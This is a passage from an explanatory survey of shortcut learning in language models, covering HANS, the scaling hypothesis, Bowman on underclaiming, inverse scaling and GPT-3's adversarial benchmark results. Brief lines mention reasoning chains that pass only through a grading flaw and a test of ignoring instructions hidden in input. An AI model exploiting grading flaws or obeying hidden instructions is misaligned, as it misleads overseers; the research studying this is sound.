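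Accuracy on MultiNLI predicted performance elsewhere much less reliably. The 100 BERT runs with nearly identical MultiNLI scores ranged from 0% to 66% accuracy on HANS's subject-object swaps. But Kaplan and colleagues' comparison was also less demanding than HANS, because none of its texts was chosen to make a superficial rule fail. Books and Wikipedia share many surface patterns with other English prose, and a model could improve on all these texts by learning those patterns better.

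Brown and colleagues extended the loss trend over another two orders of magnitude of computing power, but themselves raised the objection that the gains might come only from "modeling spurious details of our training corpus". They found that the gap between loss on training text and loss on held-out text grew very little with model size, which makes it unlikely that GPT-3 was mainly memorising documents. This is evidence against overfitting but not against shortcuts, which also work on held-out text from the same source.

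One objection was that a language model's lower loss might only reflect quirks of its training text. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, answered this mainly by reporting that lower loss went with better scores on a wide range of tasks. That answer relies on benchmark scores, which were themselves in doubt. It is not entirely circular, though, because GPT-3 had not been fine-tuned on those benchmarks and the tasks included translation, trivia and unscrambling words. A quirk of the training text would be unlikely to help with all of them.

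A model's average performance can improve without progress on particular abilities, as GPT-3's result on WiC illustrates. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) makes the more general point that loss can fall smoothly while performance improves on some tasks, levels off on others and gets worse on a few. A lower loss is therefore good evidence that a model predicts text better, but weak evidence that it has gained any one ability, such as inference.

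Researchers can test whether lower loss reflects a better command of language by comparing models of different sizes on counterexample test sets. If it does, accuracy on these sets should rise as loss falls. If the gains come mainly from surface patterns, scores could rise only on ordinary benchmarks.

### Branwen's argument that cheap tricks run out

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen gave a reason to expect that lower loss would eventually require real abilities. The essay follows a language model through training and measures its loss in bits per character:

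- At 8 bits, the model is guessing at random.
- At about 5 bits, it has learned how common each letter is and roughly how often spaces occur.
- At 3 to 4 bits, it can spell.
- Below 3 bits, it has learned which words tend to appear together, such as "Jefferson" and "Washington".
- At about 2 bits, its sentences begin to make sense.

By then the easy gains are gone, and the remaining errors concern things like whether a character is still alive or whether ice cream melts in a freezer. People reach about 0.7 bits. Branwen argued that if a model could predict every text as well as a person, including dialogue and mathematics lessons, there would be no good reason to deny that it understood them.

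The essay also explains why models use shortcuts. Branwen pictured a large network as many smaller sub-models. Those that memorise examples or use superficial features learn fastest, so they dominate if the data are limited or too uniform. With enough varied data, these sub-models make too many errors or become too large. For example, a table of memorised sums does well at first, but no table can hold all the arithmetic on the internet. Eventually the simplest sub-model that predicts the sums correctly is one that can add.

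On this account, BERT's results on HANS are unsurprising. Matching words usually worked on MultiNLI, so BERT had little reason to learn anything better.

Some of this had experimental support. Branwen cited video-game agents that learned each level separately when trained on hundreds of levels but began to handle new levels when trained on thousands. The idea of competing sub-models was more speculative, and Branwen offered it as a suggestion about questions researchers still debated.

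The essay argues that perfect prediction would require understanding, but largely assumes that training will get close enough to perfect prediction. Branwen acknowledged that it might not, because there might not be enough text in the world, the models might be far too small, or they might go on absorbing facts and surface patterns without learning to reason. Branwen had once found the argument "too much like a magic trick", but GPT-3 made it more convincing.

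GPT-3 showed that the loss was still falling, but not which abilities a further fall would bring. Branwen calculated that a thousandfold increase in computing power would lower the loss from 1.73 to 1.24, but wrote "I don't know" about what such a model could do. Branwen's essay also seems to be wrong that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, because it compares a figure in bits with one in nats, a larger unit. Measured in the same unit, the loss fell by about a quarter.

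Better prediction also need not eliminate shortcuts. Even a perfect predictor would use a cue that is usually right, combining it with everything else in the text. The argument therefore implies only that a good enough model will override the cue when the context contradicts it. How soon a model learns to do this depends on how often the training text contains such contradictions. If they are rare, errors on them barely raise the loss, so training does little to correct them.

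Brown and colleagues were more cautious than Branwen. They thought scaling up pure text prediction was "likely to hit limits", partly because it treats every word as equally important and gives the model no experience of the physical world. They suggested adding images, human feedback and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay critical of the enthusiasts, went further and predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, only better at producing text that sounded like abstract reasoning. Later systems did become much better at reasoning, though with extra training for it.

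In the 2022 follow-up *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Branwen wrote that "the curves have not bent". This supports the forecast about loss. For shortcuts, the hypothesis predicts that small models will fail on counterexamples and that larger ones, trained on more varied text, will start to get them right, perhaps suddenly. Because it does not specify a size, its supporters can always blame a failure on the model being too small. But if loss kept falling across a wide range of model sizes and accuracy on counterexamples did not rise, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

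### Bowman on outdated failures

Bowman, who had called benchmarking "broken" earlier in 2021, agreed that hype was a serious problem and that studies such as HANS had exposed it. But *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that researchers had overcorrected and were underclaiming, meaning that they made statements implying the best systems were much less capable than they were.

Bowman's main example was a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to the passages in SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The additions fooled the best systems of the time but not people. The table lists the F1 scores Bowman collected for those systems and two later ones. F1 gives partial credit for partly correct answers.

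| Model | Year | Original passages | Harder altered set | Easier altered set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet (several models combined) | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, pretrained models had halved the error on both altered sets. Yet in 2020 Linzen cited the 2017 study as evidence that "current deep learning systems" behave unpredictably on unfamiliar kinds of data, without saying that the study had tested models that predated pretraining. Bowman was right to object to the citation, but other results supported Linzen's claim better. BERT had averaged only 12% accuracy on HANS's counterexamples, and XLNet still lost 20 points on the harder SQuAD set.

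Even studies of pretrained models were often out of date. In a random sample of ten papers analysing such models from a 2021 conference, Bowman found none that examined a model released after summer 2019 and five that examined only BERT. Readers of the literature would therefore compare the successes of new systems with the weaknesses of old ones. On SuperGLUE's Winograd questions, for example, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%. Researchers could usually have run the same analysis on newer models with few changes.

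Bowman also objected to how people cited Bender and Koller. Their argument was about meaning, and they made no prediction about how well a model trained only on text would do on text-only tasks. One paper nevertheless cited them for the finding that fine-tuned models exploit biased patterns. Another cited them to motivate a new training technique that still used only text, and so could not have solved the problem they raised.

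A similar mistake was easy to make with adversarially built benchmarks, since the model they target can score zero by design. Bowman noted that people disagree about NLI labels often enough that one could even build a test on which a careful human scored zero. Yet one paper used the low scores on Adversarial NLI to claim that language models ignore negation.

Bowman thought underclaiming could do harm. A company that finds a system works well has little reason to believe researchers who say the system understands nothing, and may then ignore their warnings that it is biased. Underclaiming would also leave people unprepared for more capable systems, which he expected to disrupt education, medicine and law and possibly pose catastrophic risks. He did not expect scale to solve everything, and saw no reason to think larger models would be satisfactorily free of social bias.

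Bowman proposed that anyone reporting a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He did not propose the same rule for successes, since developers try to preserve successes and eliminate failures in the next generation of models.

In *Podcast episode*, the Stanford linguist Chris Potts (2023) raised the opposite concern with Bowman, his former doctoral student. Potts often heard from people with dangerous plans for language technology, and gave the invented but typical example of someone using a model trained on film reviews to judge job applications. He was tempted to tell such people that it would never work, even if that understated what some system could do, because saying so might prevent harm. Bowman replied that his paper was about how researchers talk to one another,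 and that there was already solid evidence against using such a model to screen applicants. Potts agreed that researchers should not cite a 2017 paper to show that current models cannot handle negation.

Hype may not be the main reason for underclaiming. Researchers who introduce a new method have an incentive to make existing ones look bad, and some of Bowman's examples come from such papers. Reminding researchers that exaggerated pessimism is harmful would do little to weaken that incentive, though Bowman's reporting rule might still help.

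If Bowman is right, new models should do much better than old ones on the tests that the old ones failed, even if they still use some shortcuts. The SQuAD results fit that prediction, but the newest model tested dates from 2019.

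## Whether larger and better-trained models use shortcuts less

The SQuAD scores that Bowman collected came from systems that differed in design, size and training at once. To find out what makes a model rely less on shortcuts, researchers need to fine-tune several models on the same task and test them where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Such studies mostly found that pretraining on more text helped. Using a larger model helped in some experiments, made no difference in others, and sometimes made things worse.

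### Unfamiliar text and counterexamples

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, used seven datasets to test models on realistic changes in the source of the text, for example by training them on short reviews by film critics and testing them on long ones by ordinary viewers. Pretrained models often lost less accuracy than older ones. On a task of rating how similar two sentences are in meaning, an older network's performance fell by over 35%, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model trained only on MultiNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on that genre, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations.

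Size did not explain the benefit, since larger versions of BERT and of ALBERT, a variant that reuses the same weights in every layer, did not narrow the gap between familiar and unfamiliar text. RoBERTa was more robust than the larger BERT, and Hendrycks and colleagues thought its larger and more varied pretraining data might be the reason. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the older networks used word vectors derived from about 840 billion tokens of text, while BERT learned from about 3 billion. However, *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten models and found the pretrained ones less robust than older ones when the data were noisy.

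These results are weak evidence about shortcuts, because shortcuts can carry over to new genres, as the hypothesis-only tests on MultiNLI had shown. HANS is a stricter test because following word overlap gives the wrong answer half the time. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, 2020) and Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (*Generalization in NLI*, 2021) fine-tuned models of different sizes on MultiNLI and scored them on HANS. The MultiNLI scores in the table are from the 2021 paper.

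| Model | Parameters (millions) | MultiNLI | HANS, Bhargava and colleagues | HANS, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | 4.4 | 67.4% | 50.0% | – |
| BERT-mini | 11.3 | 76.3% | 52.3% | – |
| BERT-small | 29.1 | 78.4% | 51.1% | – |
| BERT-medium | 41.7 | 80.0% | 52.0% | – |
| BERT-base | 110 | 84.0% | 69.0% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 340 | 86.5% | 77.8% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 125 | 87.5% | 77.7% | 74.1% |
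| RoBERTa-large | 355 | 90.0% | 82.1% | 77.1% |
| ALBERT-base | 11 | 84.2% | 69.2% | – |
| ALBERT-large | 17 | 85.5% | 70.5% | – |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, accuracy on MultiNLI rose by almost 13 points, while accuracy on HANS stayed close to 50%. As the sceptics would expect, a better benchmark score in that range did not indicate less reliance on word overlap. In models larger than BERT-medium, the two scores rose together. Parameter count was not the only factor, since RoBERTa-base matched BERT-large with about a third of the parameters, and ALBERT-base matched BERT-base with a tenth.

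Even RoBERTa-large was far from solving HANS. Its overall score was 82%, so if it got every example right where the heuristics work, it got only 64% of the counterexamples right. Small differences in the table mean little, because the same BERT-base model averaged 54% when Bhargava and colleagues trained it with a standard software library and 69% when they used their own code.

They also tried four other remedies. Two of these, processing the premise and hypothesis separately and subtracting superficial features from the model's representations, left the models near chance on HANS. The researchers judged larger models the most promising of the five strategies.

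Another of their experiments suggests that a model can score well on HANS and still be biased. They took the MultiNLI training examples on which BERT-base and RoBERTa-base were least confident and corrupted random characters in some of the words. Accuracy on entailed pairs rose by 12 to 36 points and accuracy on contradictions fell by 8 to 29, even though the corruption reduced word overlap, which might be expected to make the models predict entailment less often. The models seem to default to entailment when they cannot detect a subtler pattern.

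### The few examples that contradict the shortcut

Tu and colleagues investigated why pretraining helped. BERT's architecture alone was not enough, because a version that started from random weights scored 49.9% on HANS. MultiNLI contains some HANS-like counterexamples, which complicates the common explanation that varied pretraining text prepares a model for patterns missing from its fine-tuning data. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but does not entail it. McCoy and colleagues had counted 261, and *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* gives 241, so the count evidently depends on how each paper matches words. By any of these counts, such pairs make up less than 0.2% of the training set.

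To test whether the models were learning from such examples, the researchers ranked the non-entailed pairs by word overlap and removed them, starting with those with the most overlap. The more they removed, the worse every model did on HANS. With 6.4% of the training data gone, most of the pretrained models were close to chance and no better than models without pretraining, though RoBERTa-large held up slightly better than the others. Removing the same number of examples at random did not cause this decline.

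Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn more from the few exceptions in the training data, rather than making them rely less on word overlap in general. The experiment does not show that the 727 full-overlap pairs were enough on their own, since 6.4% of MultiNLI is about 25,000 pairs, most of which must have had only partial overlap.

The models also learned the exceptions late. BERT-base's accuracy on MultiNLI levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Researchers usually stop training when accuracy on the ordinary test set stops improving, so some of the early failures on HANS came from models that could have improved with more training.

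The gains did not extend to every shortcut. In Quora Question Pairs, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, pairs with identical words are nearly always paraphrases. The PAWS test set breaks that pattern with pairs such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?" BERT-base scored 36.1% on PAWS, BERT-large 40.1% and RoBERTa-large 39.5%, while BERT without pretraining scored 40.6%. The Quora data contain 247 similar counterexamples, but these seem to be harder to learn from. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on up to about 12,000 examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS. PAWS sentences are longer than those in HANS, averaging 20.7 words compared with 9.2, and have more complicated grammar.

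### How much text it takes to prefer grammar

RoBERTa's advantage over BERT could come from encoding more grammatical information or from using it more readily. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, separated these explanations by pretraining twelve RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They compared these models with the published RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on an estimated 30 billion words.

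They then fine-tuned the models on tasks that either of two rules could solve. In one task, every sentence labelled positive had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". Every negative sentence had neither property. The test sentences had one property without the other, so a model's answers showed which rule it had learned. The researchers made 20 such tasks by pairing each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features, such as sentence length and whether the words were capitalised like a title. They scored each model from −1, for always following the surface rule, to 1, for always following the grammatical one.

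When only one rule fitted the training data, most of the models could learn it, although those pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the four grammatical features. When both rules fitted, the models pretrained on up to 1 billion words generally used the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base often used the grammatical rule, and it still used the surface rule much of the time. It usually followed the grammatical rule rather than one based on the presence of "the", but the models strongly favoured capitalisation over grammatical rules.

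Warstadt and colleagues then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the surface rule. The models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to the grammatical rule when between 0.1% and 0.3% of the sentences were replaced, and those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words never fully switched. In one task, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 contradicting sentences out of 10,000 to switch.

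This is good evidence that models need much more text to tend to rely on a grammatical feature than to learn it. It is less clear how much of RoBERTa-base's advantage came from the number of words, because its pretraining data also included news and web pages, while the smaller sets contained only Wikipedia articles and books. The sentences were also artificial, and Warstadt and colleagues expected a complicated task such as inference to require still more pretraining.

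### Why pretraining and counterexamples work together

Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed a general rule: the easier it is to extract the intended feature from a pretrained model, compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples the model needs before it abandons the shortcut. They measured the difficulty of extracting a feature by its minimum description length (MDL), which is low when a classifier quickly learns to detect the feature from the model's representations. They then compared the two features:

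$$\text{relative extractability} = \frac{\text{MDL}(\text{shortcut})}{\text{MDL}(\text{intended feature})}$$

A higher ratio means the intended feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. In a test with sequences of ten numbers, the shortcut was whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended rule was whether the sequence contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network stopped using the shortcut once counterexamples reached 0.1% of the training data. When the intended rule was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept using the shortcut even with many counterexamples.

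Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with language models that had to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Across 20 pairs of features, models tended to need a smaller share of counterexamples to perform nearly perfectly when the ratio was higher. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. The researchers noted that they had not shown the relationship to be causal. That would require changing how extractable a feature is and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the idea to models trained with rewards.

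A simple example shows how the two factors interact. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 pairs whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words, and 890 are entailed while 110 are not. This is the 89% to 11% split that McCoy and colleagues found in MultiNLI. A model that looks only at word overlap can do no better than give entailment a probability of 0.89 every time. Its average loss is then

$$-0.89\ln 0.89 - 0.11\ln 0.11 \approx 0.35$$

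A model that uses grammar correctly could reduce the loss from relying on overlap almost to zero, so training pushes the model towards grammar. If only 1% of the pairs were counterexamples, that loss would be about 0.06, and the push would be only a sixth as strong.

Pretraining affects what share of the training pairs must be counterexamples before a model stops using the shortcut. To use invented thresholds, a weakly pretrained model might switch to grammar only when at least 20% of the pairs are counterexamples, and a well-pretrained one when at least 5% are. If 110 of 1,000 pairs (11%) are counterexamples, the weakly pretrained model keeps the shortcut and scores 89% on an ordinary test but 0% on counterexamples. The well-pretrained model learns the grammatical rule and does well on both. If researchers remove all but 20 of the counterexamples, the share falls to about 2%, and both models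 use the shortcut.

This account fits most of the results on HANS. Tu and colleagues found that removing counterexamples made pretrained models fail, and Min and colleagues had found that adding a few hundred subject-object swaps helped BERT. The account also suggests why models take so long to learn the exceptions, since errors on these rare pairs add very little to the total loss.

### When larger networks memorise the exceptions

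A model can also reduce its training loss on the 110 counterexamples by memorising them. It then gets every training example right but still fails on new counterexamples. Larger networks can memorise more, which is one reason they might rely more on shortcuts.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that larger image classifiers can do worse on rare groups. One task was to recognise blonde hair in a set of celebrity photographs in which very few of the blonde people were men. The researchers weighted the training examples so that every combination of hair colour and gender counted equally, then measured the error on whichever group the network did worst on. That error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and above 60% for networks large enough to fit every training example, although the larger networks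 had better average accuracy.

In a simulation by Sagawa and colleagues where the shortcut held for 90% of the examples, worst-group error rose from 28.5% for the best small model to about 55% for very large ones. When the shortcut held for only half of the examples, larger models no longer did worse. The researchers concluded that large networks tend to learn solutions that require memorising few examples. When a shortcut covers most of the data, using it and memorising the exceptions may take less memorisation than using a noisier but more reliable feature. For these networks, discarding most of the examples where the shortcut held worked better than giving extra weight to those where it failed.

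Sagawa and colleagues saw harm from size only when they gave rare groups extra weight, so their finding does not carry over directly to language models fine-tuned in the usual way. Under ordinary training, the worst group did badly at every size. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, studied ordinary training more broadly, using images and MultiNLI. Size neither helped nor hurt the worst group when models started from random weights, but larger pretrained BERT models did steadily better on MultiNLI's worst group. Pham and colleagues suggested that pretraining may allow larger models to benefit from their size, which fits the idea that pretraining makes the intended features easier to use.

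### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Inverse scaling means that performance on a task gets worse as models get larger or train on more data. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find examples. Of the 99 submissions, 11 won prizes. The contest prompted models without fine-tuning them on the tasks, so it tested what they had learned from pretraining and general instruction training. People agreed with the official answers at least 98% of the time.

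McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes:

- Memorised text can override the prompt. Asked to end a famous saying about absence with the word "heavy", larger models were more likely to give the usual ending, "fonder".
- Models can imitate human mistakes, such as rejecting a valid logical argument that many people also get wrong.
- An easier task can distract from the real one. Asked what a beagle is *not*, larger models tended to choose "dog", while small ones guessed.
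- Correct examples in the prompt can share an accidental pattern.

The last cause is closest to shortcut learning in fine-tuned models. One task, Hindsight Neglect, asks whether someone was right to take a bet. In the ten solved examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. The final question reverses this, for instance with a person who wins $5 despite a 94% chance of losing $50. Small models answered at random. Larger ones learned from the examples to judge the bet by its outcome, and scored below chance. This supports Niven and Kao's warning that stronger learners can find shortcuts that weaker ones miss.

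But several trends reversed when researchers tested larger models. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the 11 tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. As the models grew, performance fell and then rose on six tasks and rose throughout on one. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen across three sizes of GPT-3 and in GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 reached 100%.

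Wei and colleagues suggested that small models can do neither the real task nor the distracting one, medium-sized models can do only the distracting one, and large models can do the real task. They did not test this explanation. Adding one solved example to the prompt made the four remaining trends flat or U-shaped, and examples with step-by-step reasoning helped further on most tasks.

Some tasks remained unsolved after the trend reversed. On several tasks, PaLM's largest model did no better than its smallest, and GPT-4 did worse than every GPT-3 model on the altered sayings. On a task that required models to ignore instructions hidden in the input, performance instead improved with size at first, then declined as models became better at following instructions. The contest selected for failures, so it cannot show how common inverse scaling is. It does show that a trend among smaller models,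 good or bad, may not continue in larger ones.

### Shortcuts in recent models

Larger models still need counterexamples in their training data. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* reports on a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, about 20 times the size of BERT-large, fine-tuned on artificial NLI data in which every entailed pair had full word overlap and no other pair did. Its accuracy on HANS's overlap counterexamples fell towards zero. Nothing in the fine-tuning data contradicted the shortcut, so this is the result one would expect from Lovering and colleagues' account when the shortcut is easy to detect.

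*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) compared Llama models of different sizes and found no consistent benefit from size. In one instruction-following test, 90% of the fine-tuning data had a spurious pattern. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 33.8%, the 8-billion one 33.4% and the 70-billion one 31.4%. When the models were instead trained on pairs of better and worse answers, scores rose with size, from 35.8% to 37.2% and 38.2%. These differences are small, and the training method seems to matter at least as much as size.

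Reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to reason and use tools, can also teach shortcuts. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained an agent on mathematics problems and on factual questions, for which web search was useful, and added an irrelevant tag to some of the factual questions. When the tag appeared in mathematics problems, the agent made many more needless searches. A corresponding tag in the mathematics training data had almost no effect on how often the agent ran code for factual questions. The agent had improved steadily on factual questions but hardly at all on mathematics, so it may have learned the shortcut only where training was changing its behaviour.

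A model that writes out its reasoning can still use a shortcut. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) defines shortcut reasoning as a plausible chain of steps whose answer passes only when a hint or a grading flaw is present. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models that learned to calculate $(a-b) \times c$ in two steps relied less on the intermediate step when they had a clue such as $c = 0$, which makes the answer 0 whatever $a$ and $b$ are. A survey, *Opening the Black Box* (2026), describes models that treat subtraction as if the order of the numbers did not matter, much as BERT had treated word order on HANS.

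Longer reasoning can make a model more likely to use irrelevant information. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as how many fruits they have if they have an apple and an orange, and added distracting statements about probability. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to 85–90% as its reasoning grew longer. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's longest answers were right 30% of the time, compared with 70% for its shortest.

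The DeepSeek result does not show that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more after it has already gone wrong. When Gema and colleagues controlled the amount of reasoning, R1 showed no such drop, but Claude Opus 4 still did. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and performance on the old Inverse Scaling Prize tasks declined little with longer reasoning. In another test, models predicted students' grades from information that was partly misleading. With more reasoning, some models moved from sensible assumptions to plausible but wrong predictors. Adding a few solved examples to the prompt largely corrected this.

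## What GPT-3's scores on adversarially built tests showed

Researchers could also test the scaling hypothesis on adversarially built benchmarks, where the cues behind high scores on SNLI and MultiNLI should help less. If larger models were only getting better at using such cues, their scores on these benchmarks should stay low. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions on three of them, Adversarial NLI, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, with solved examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning. The largest model did well on HellaSwag and WinoGrande but scored close to chance on most of Adversarial NLI.

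### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

The writers of Adversarial NLI had tried to fool BERT in the first round and RoBERTa in the second and third. With 50 solved examples in the prompt, the seven smaller models all scored about 33%, which is chance. The 175-billion-parameter model did better on the third round, where Brown and colleagues reported that it closed almost half the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model. The share of the gap is

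$$\frac{\text{GPT-3's score} - \text{chance}}{\text{best fine-tuned score} - \text{chance}} = \frac{40.2 - 33.3}{48.3 - 33.3} \approx 0.46$$

The last column of the table shows how many standard deviations above chance GPT-3 scored, based on the variation expected if a model guessed every answer.

| Round | Test questions | GPT-3 | Best fine-tuned model | Share of the gap closed | Lead over chance (standard deviations) |
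|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 36.8% | 73.8% | 9% | 2.3 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 34.0% | 50.7% | 4% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 40.2% | 48.3% | 46% | 5.0 |

GPT-3's seven-point lead over guessing on Round 3 is too large to be luck. Brown and colleagues put the standard deviation for that round at 1.2 points, which is right for 1,500 questions. The round has only 1,200, so the figure should be nearer 1.4, but the correction doesn't change the conclusion. The Round 1 result is less secure. A guessing model would do that well about once in a hundred tries, and Brown and colleagues reported 72 scores on this benchmark (eight models, three rounds, and prompts with no examples, one example or 50), so one score that high could be chance. On Round 2, GPT-3 was indistinguishable from guessing.

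The phrase "almost half the gap" also makes the result sound better than it was, because even the best fine-tuned model got fewer than half of the Round 3 questions right. A model that could solve a tenth of the questions and guessed at random on the rest would score about 40%. Even the hypothesis-only RoBERTa scored 42.8% on the same questions, though it had been fine-tuned on more than 160,000 Adversarial NLI examples.

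GPT-3 looks stronger when compared with models that had not trained on Round 3 examples. The best of these in Nie and colleagues' experiments was a BERT model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and the first two rounds, which scored 33.4%. RoBERTa, trained on the same data plus a fact-checking dataset, scored 20.4%, but the Round 3 writers were trying to fool RoBERTa, so its score was bound to be low. BERT is a fairer comparison, and it scored at chance after training on hundreds of thousands of NLI examples, whereas GPT-3 scored above chance when given only 50 examples.

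Oddly, GPT-3 did best on Round 3, which was the hardest round for fine-tuned models. It may have been worse at questions involving numbers, which were less common in that round. For *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) had a linguist label the kinds of reasoning needed for all 3,200 development questions. Numbers, often dates and ages, mattered in 41% of the questions in Round 1 and 39% in Round 2, but only 20% in Round 3. However, Round 3 also drew on news, fiction and other sources besides Wikipedia, so the numbers may not be the explanation.

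### HellaSwag, WinoGrande and two ordinary tests

GPT-3 did much better on the two benchmarks that researchers had built by filtering. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible ending to a passage, it scored 79.3%, compared with 85.6% for the best fine-tuned model and 95.6% for people. GPT-3 thus closed about 90% of the gap between chance and the best fine-tuned model. On WinoGrande it scored 77.7%, compared with 84.6% for the best fine-tuned model and 94.0% for people, and closed 80% of the same gap.

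These results are harder to attribute to the benchmarks' own artifacts than the fine-tuned scores were. RoBERTa had needed about 40,000 WinoGrande training questions to reach 79.1%. GPT-3 came close with 50 and scored 70.2% with none. On HellaSwag, GPT-3 scored 78.9% without examples, and adding them made almost no difference. GPT-3 had learned most of what it was using in pretraining. That could still include a shortcut, such as recognising machine-written endings, and Brown and colleagues did not test GPT-3 on the endings alone.

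Compared with the best fine-tuned models, GPT-3 did worse on two non-adversarial SuperGLUE tasks. On RTE, an NLI task, it scored 69.0%, close to a fine-tuned BERT's 71.7% but far below the best model's 92.5%. On WiC, a word-sense task, it did no better than guessing, while the best fine-tuned model scored 76.1%.

The next table shows few-shot accuracy for all eight models. The RTE scores come from the dataset's 277 development questions, so the largest model's score differs from the 69.0% above.

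| Parameters | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | RTE | Adversarial NLI, Round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 33.5% | 51.3% | 52.3% | 32.1% |
| 350 million | 43.1% | 52.6% | 48.4% | 32.5% |
| 760 million | 51.3% | 57.5% | 46.9% | 30.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 54.9% | 59.1% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| 2.7 billion | 62.9% | 62.6% | 56.3% | 33.5% |
| 6.7 billion | 67.3% | 67.4% | 49.5% | 33.1% |
| 13 billion | 71.3% | 70.0% | 60.6% | 33.3% |
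| 175 billion | 79.3% | 77.7% | 72.9% | 36.8% |
| Chance | 25% | 50% | about 50% | 33.3% |

Accuracy rose steadily with model size on HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which are both adversarial, while most of the models scored near chance on RTE and Adversarial NLI. The difference follows the kind of task rather than how the tests were built. GPT-3 was good at judging which text reads more plausibly, which is close to what it had learned to do, and bad at comparing two texts and naming the relation between them. It had similar trouble with RTE and WiC, which are comparison tasks but not adversarial, so its low scores on Adversarial NLI are weak evidence that it depended on shortcuts the test's writers had blocked.

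### Whether GPT-3 had already seen the questions

Brown and colleagues checked the tests discussed above for leakage by flagging examples that shared a run of words with the training text. The table gives the results.

| Test | Examples flagged | Score on all examples | Score on unflagged examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial NLI, Round 1 | 200 of 1,000 | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial NLI, Round 2 | 177 of 1,000 | 34.0% | 35.0% |
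| Adversarial NLI, Round 3 | 196 of 1,200 | 40.2% | 40.5% |
| HellaSwag | 152 of 10,042 | 79.3% | 79.2% |
| WinoGrande | 0 of 1,267 | 77.7% | 77.7% |
| RTE | 21 of 277 | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| WiC | 49 of 638 | 51.4% | 51.3% |

Leakage does not seem to explain the results on any of these tests. Without the flagged examples, the Round 3 score is slightly higher, and the Round 1 score falls by a point, to only about 1.6 standard deviations above chance. Many of the flagged Adversarial NLI examples were probably false alarms, because the benchmark took passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-3's training text could have included a passage without the hypothesis or its label. When Brown and colleagues inspected overlaps in three reading tests, they found the passages in the training text but not the questions and answers.

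The evidence was less reassuring for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge. The check for overlap with the training text flagged 29% of its questions, and GPT-3 did three points worse on the rest. A model 25 times smaller, with much less room to memorise, showed a similar drop, so the flagged questions may have been easier. Brown and colleagues could not prove this and marked the result with an asterisk. They dropped the Children's Book Test and four Wikipedia-based tests of word prediction because almost all of that material was in the training text. The check matched runs of words, so it could also miss paraphrased questions.

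### Flat curves and late jumps

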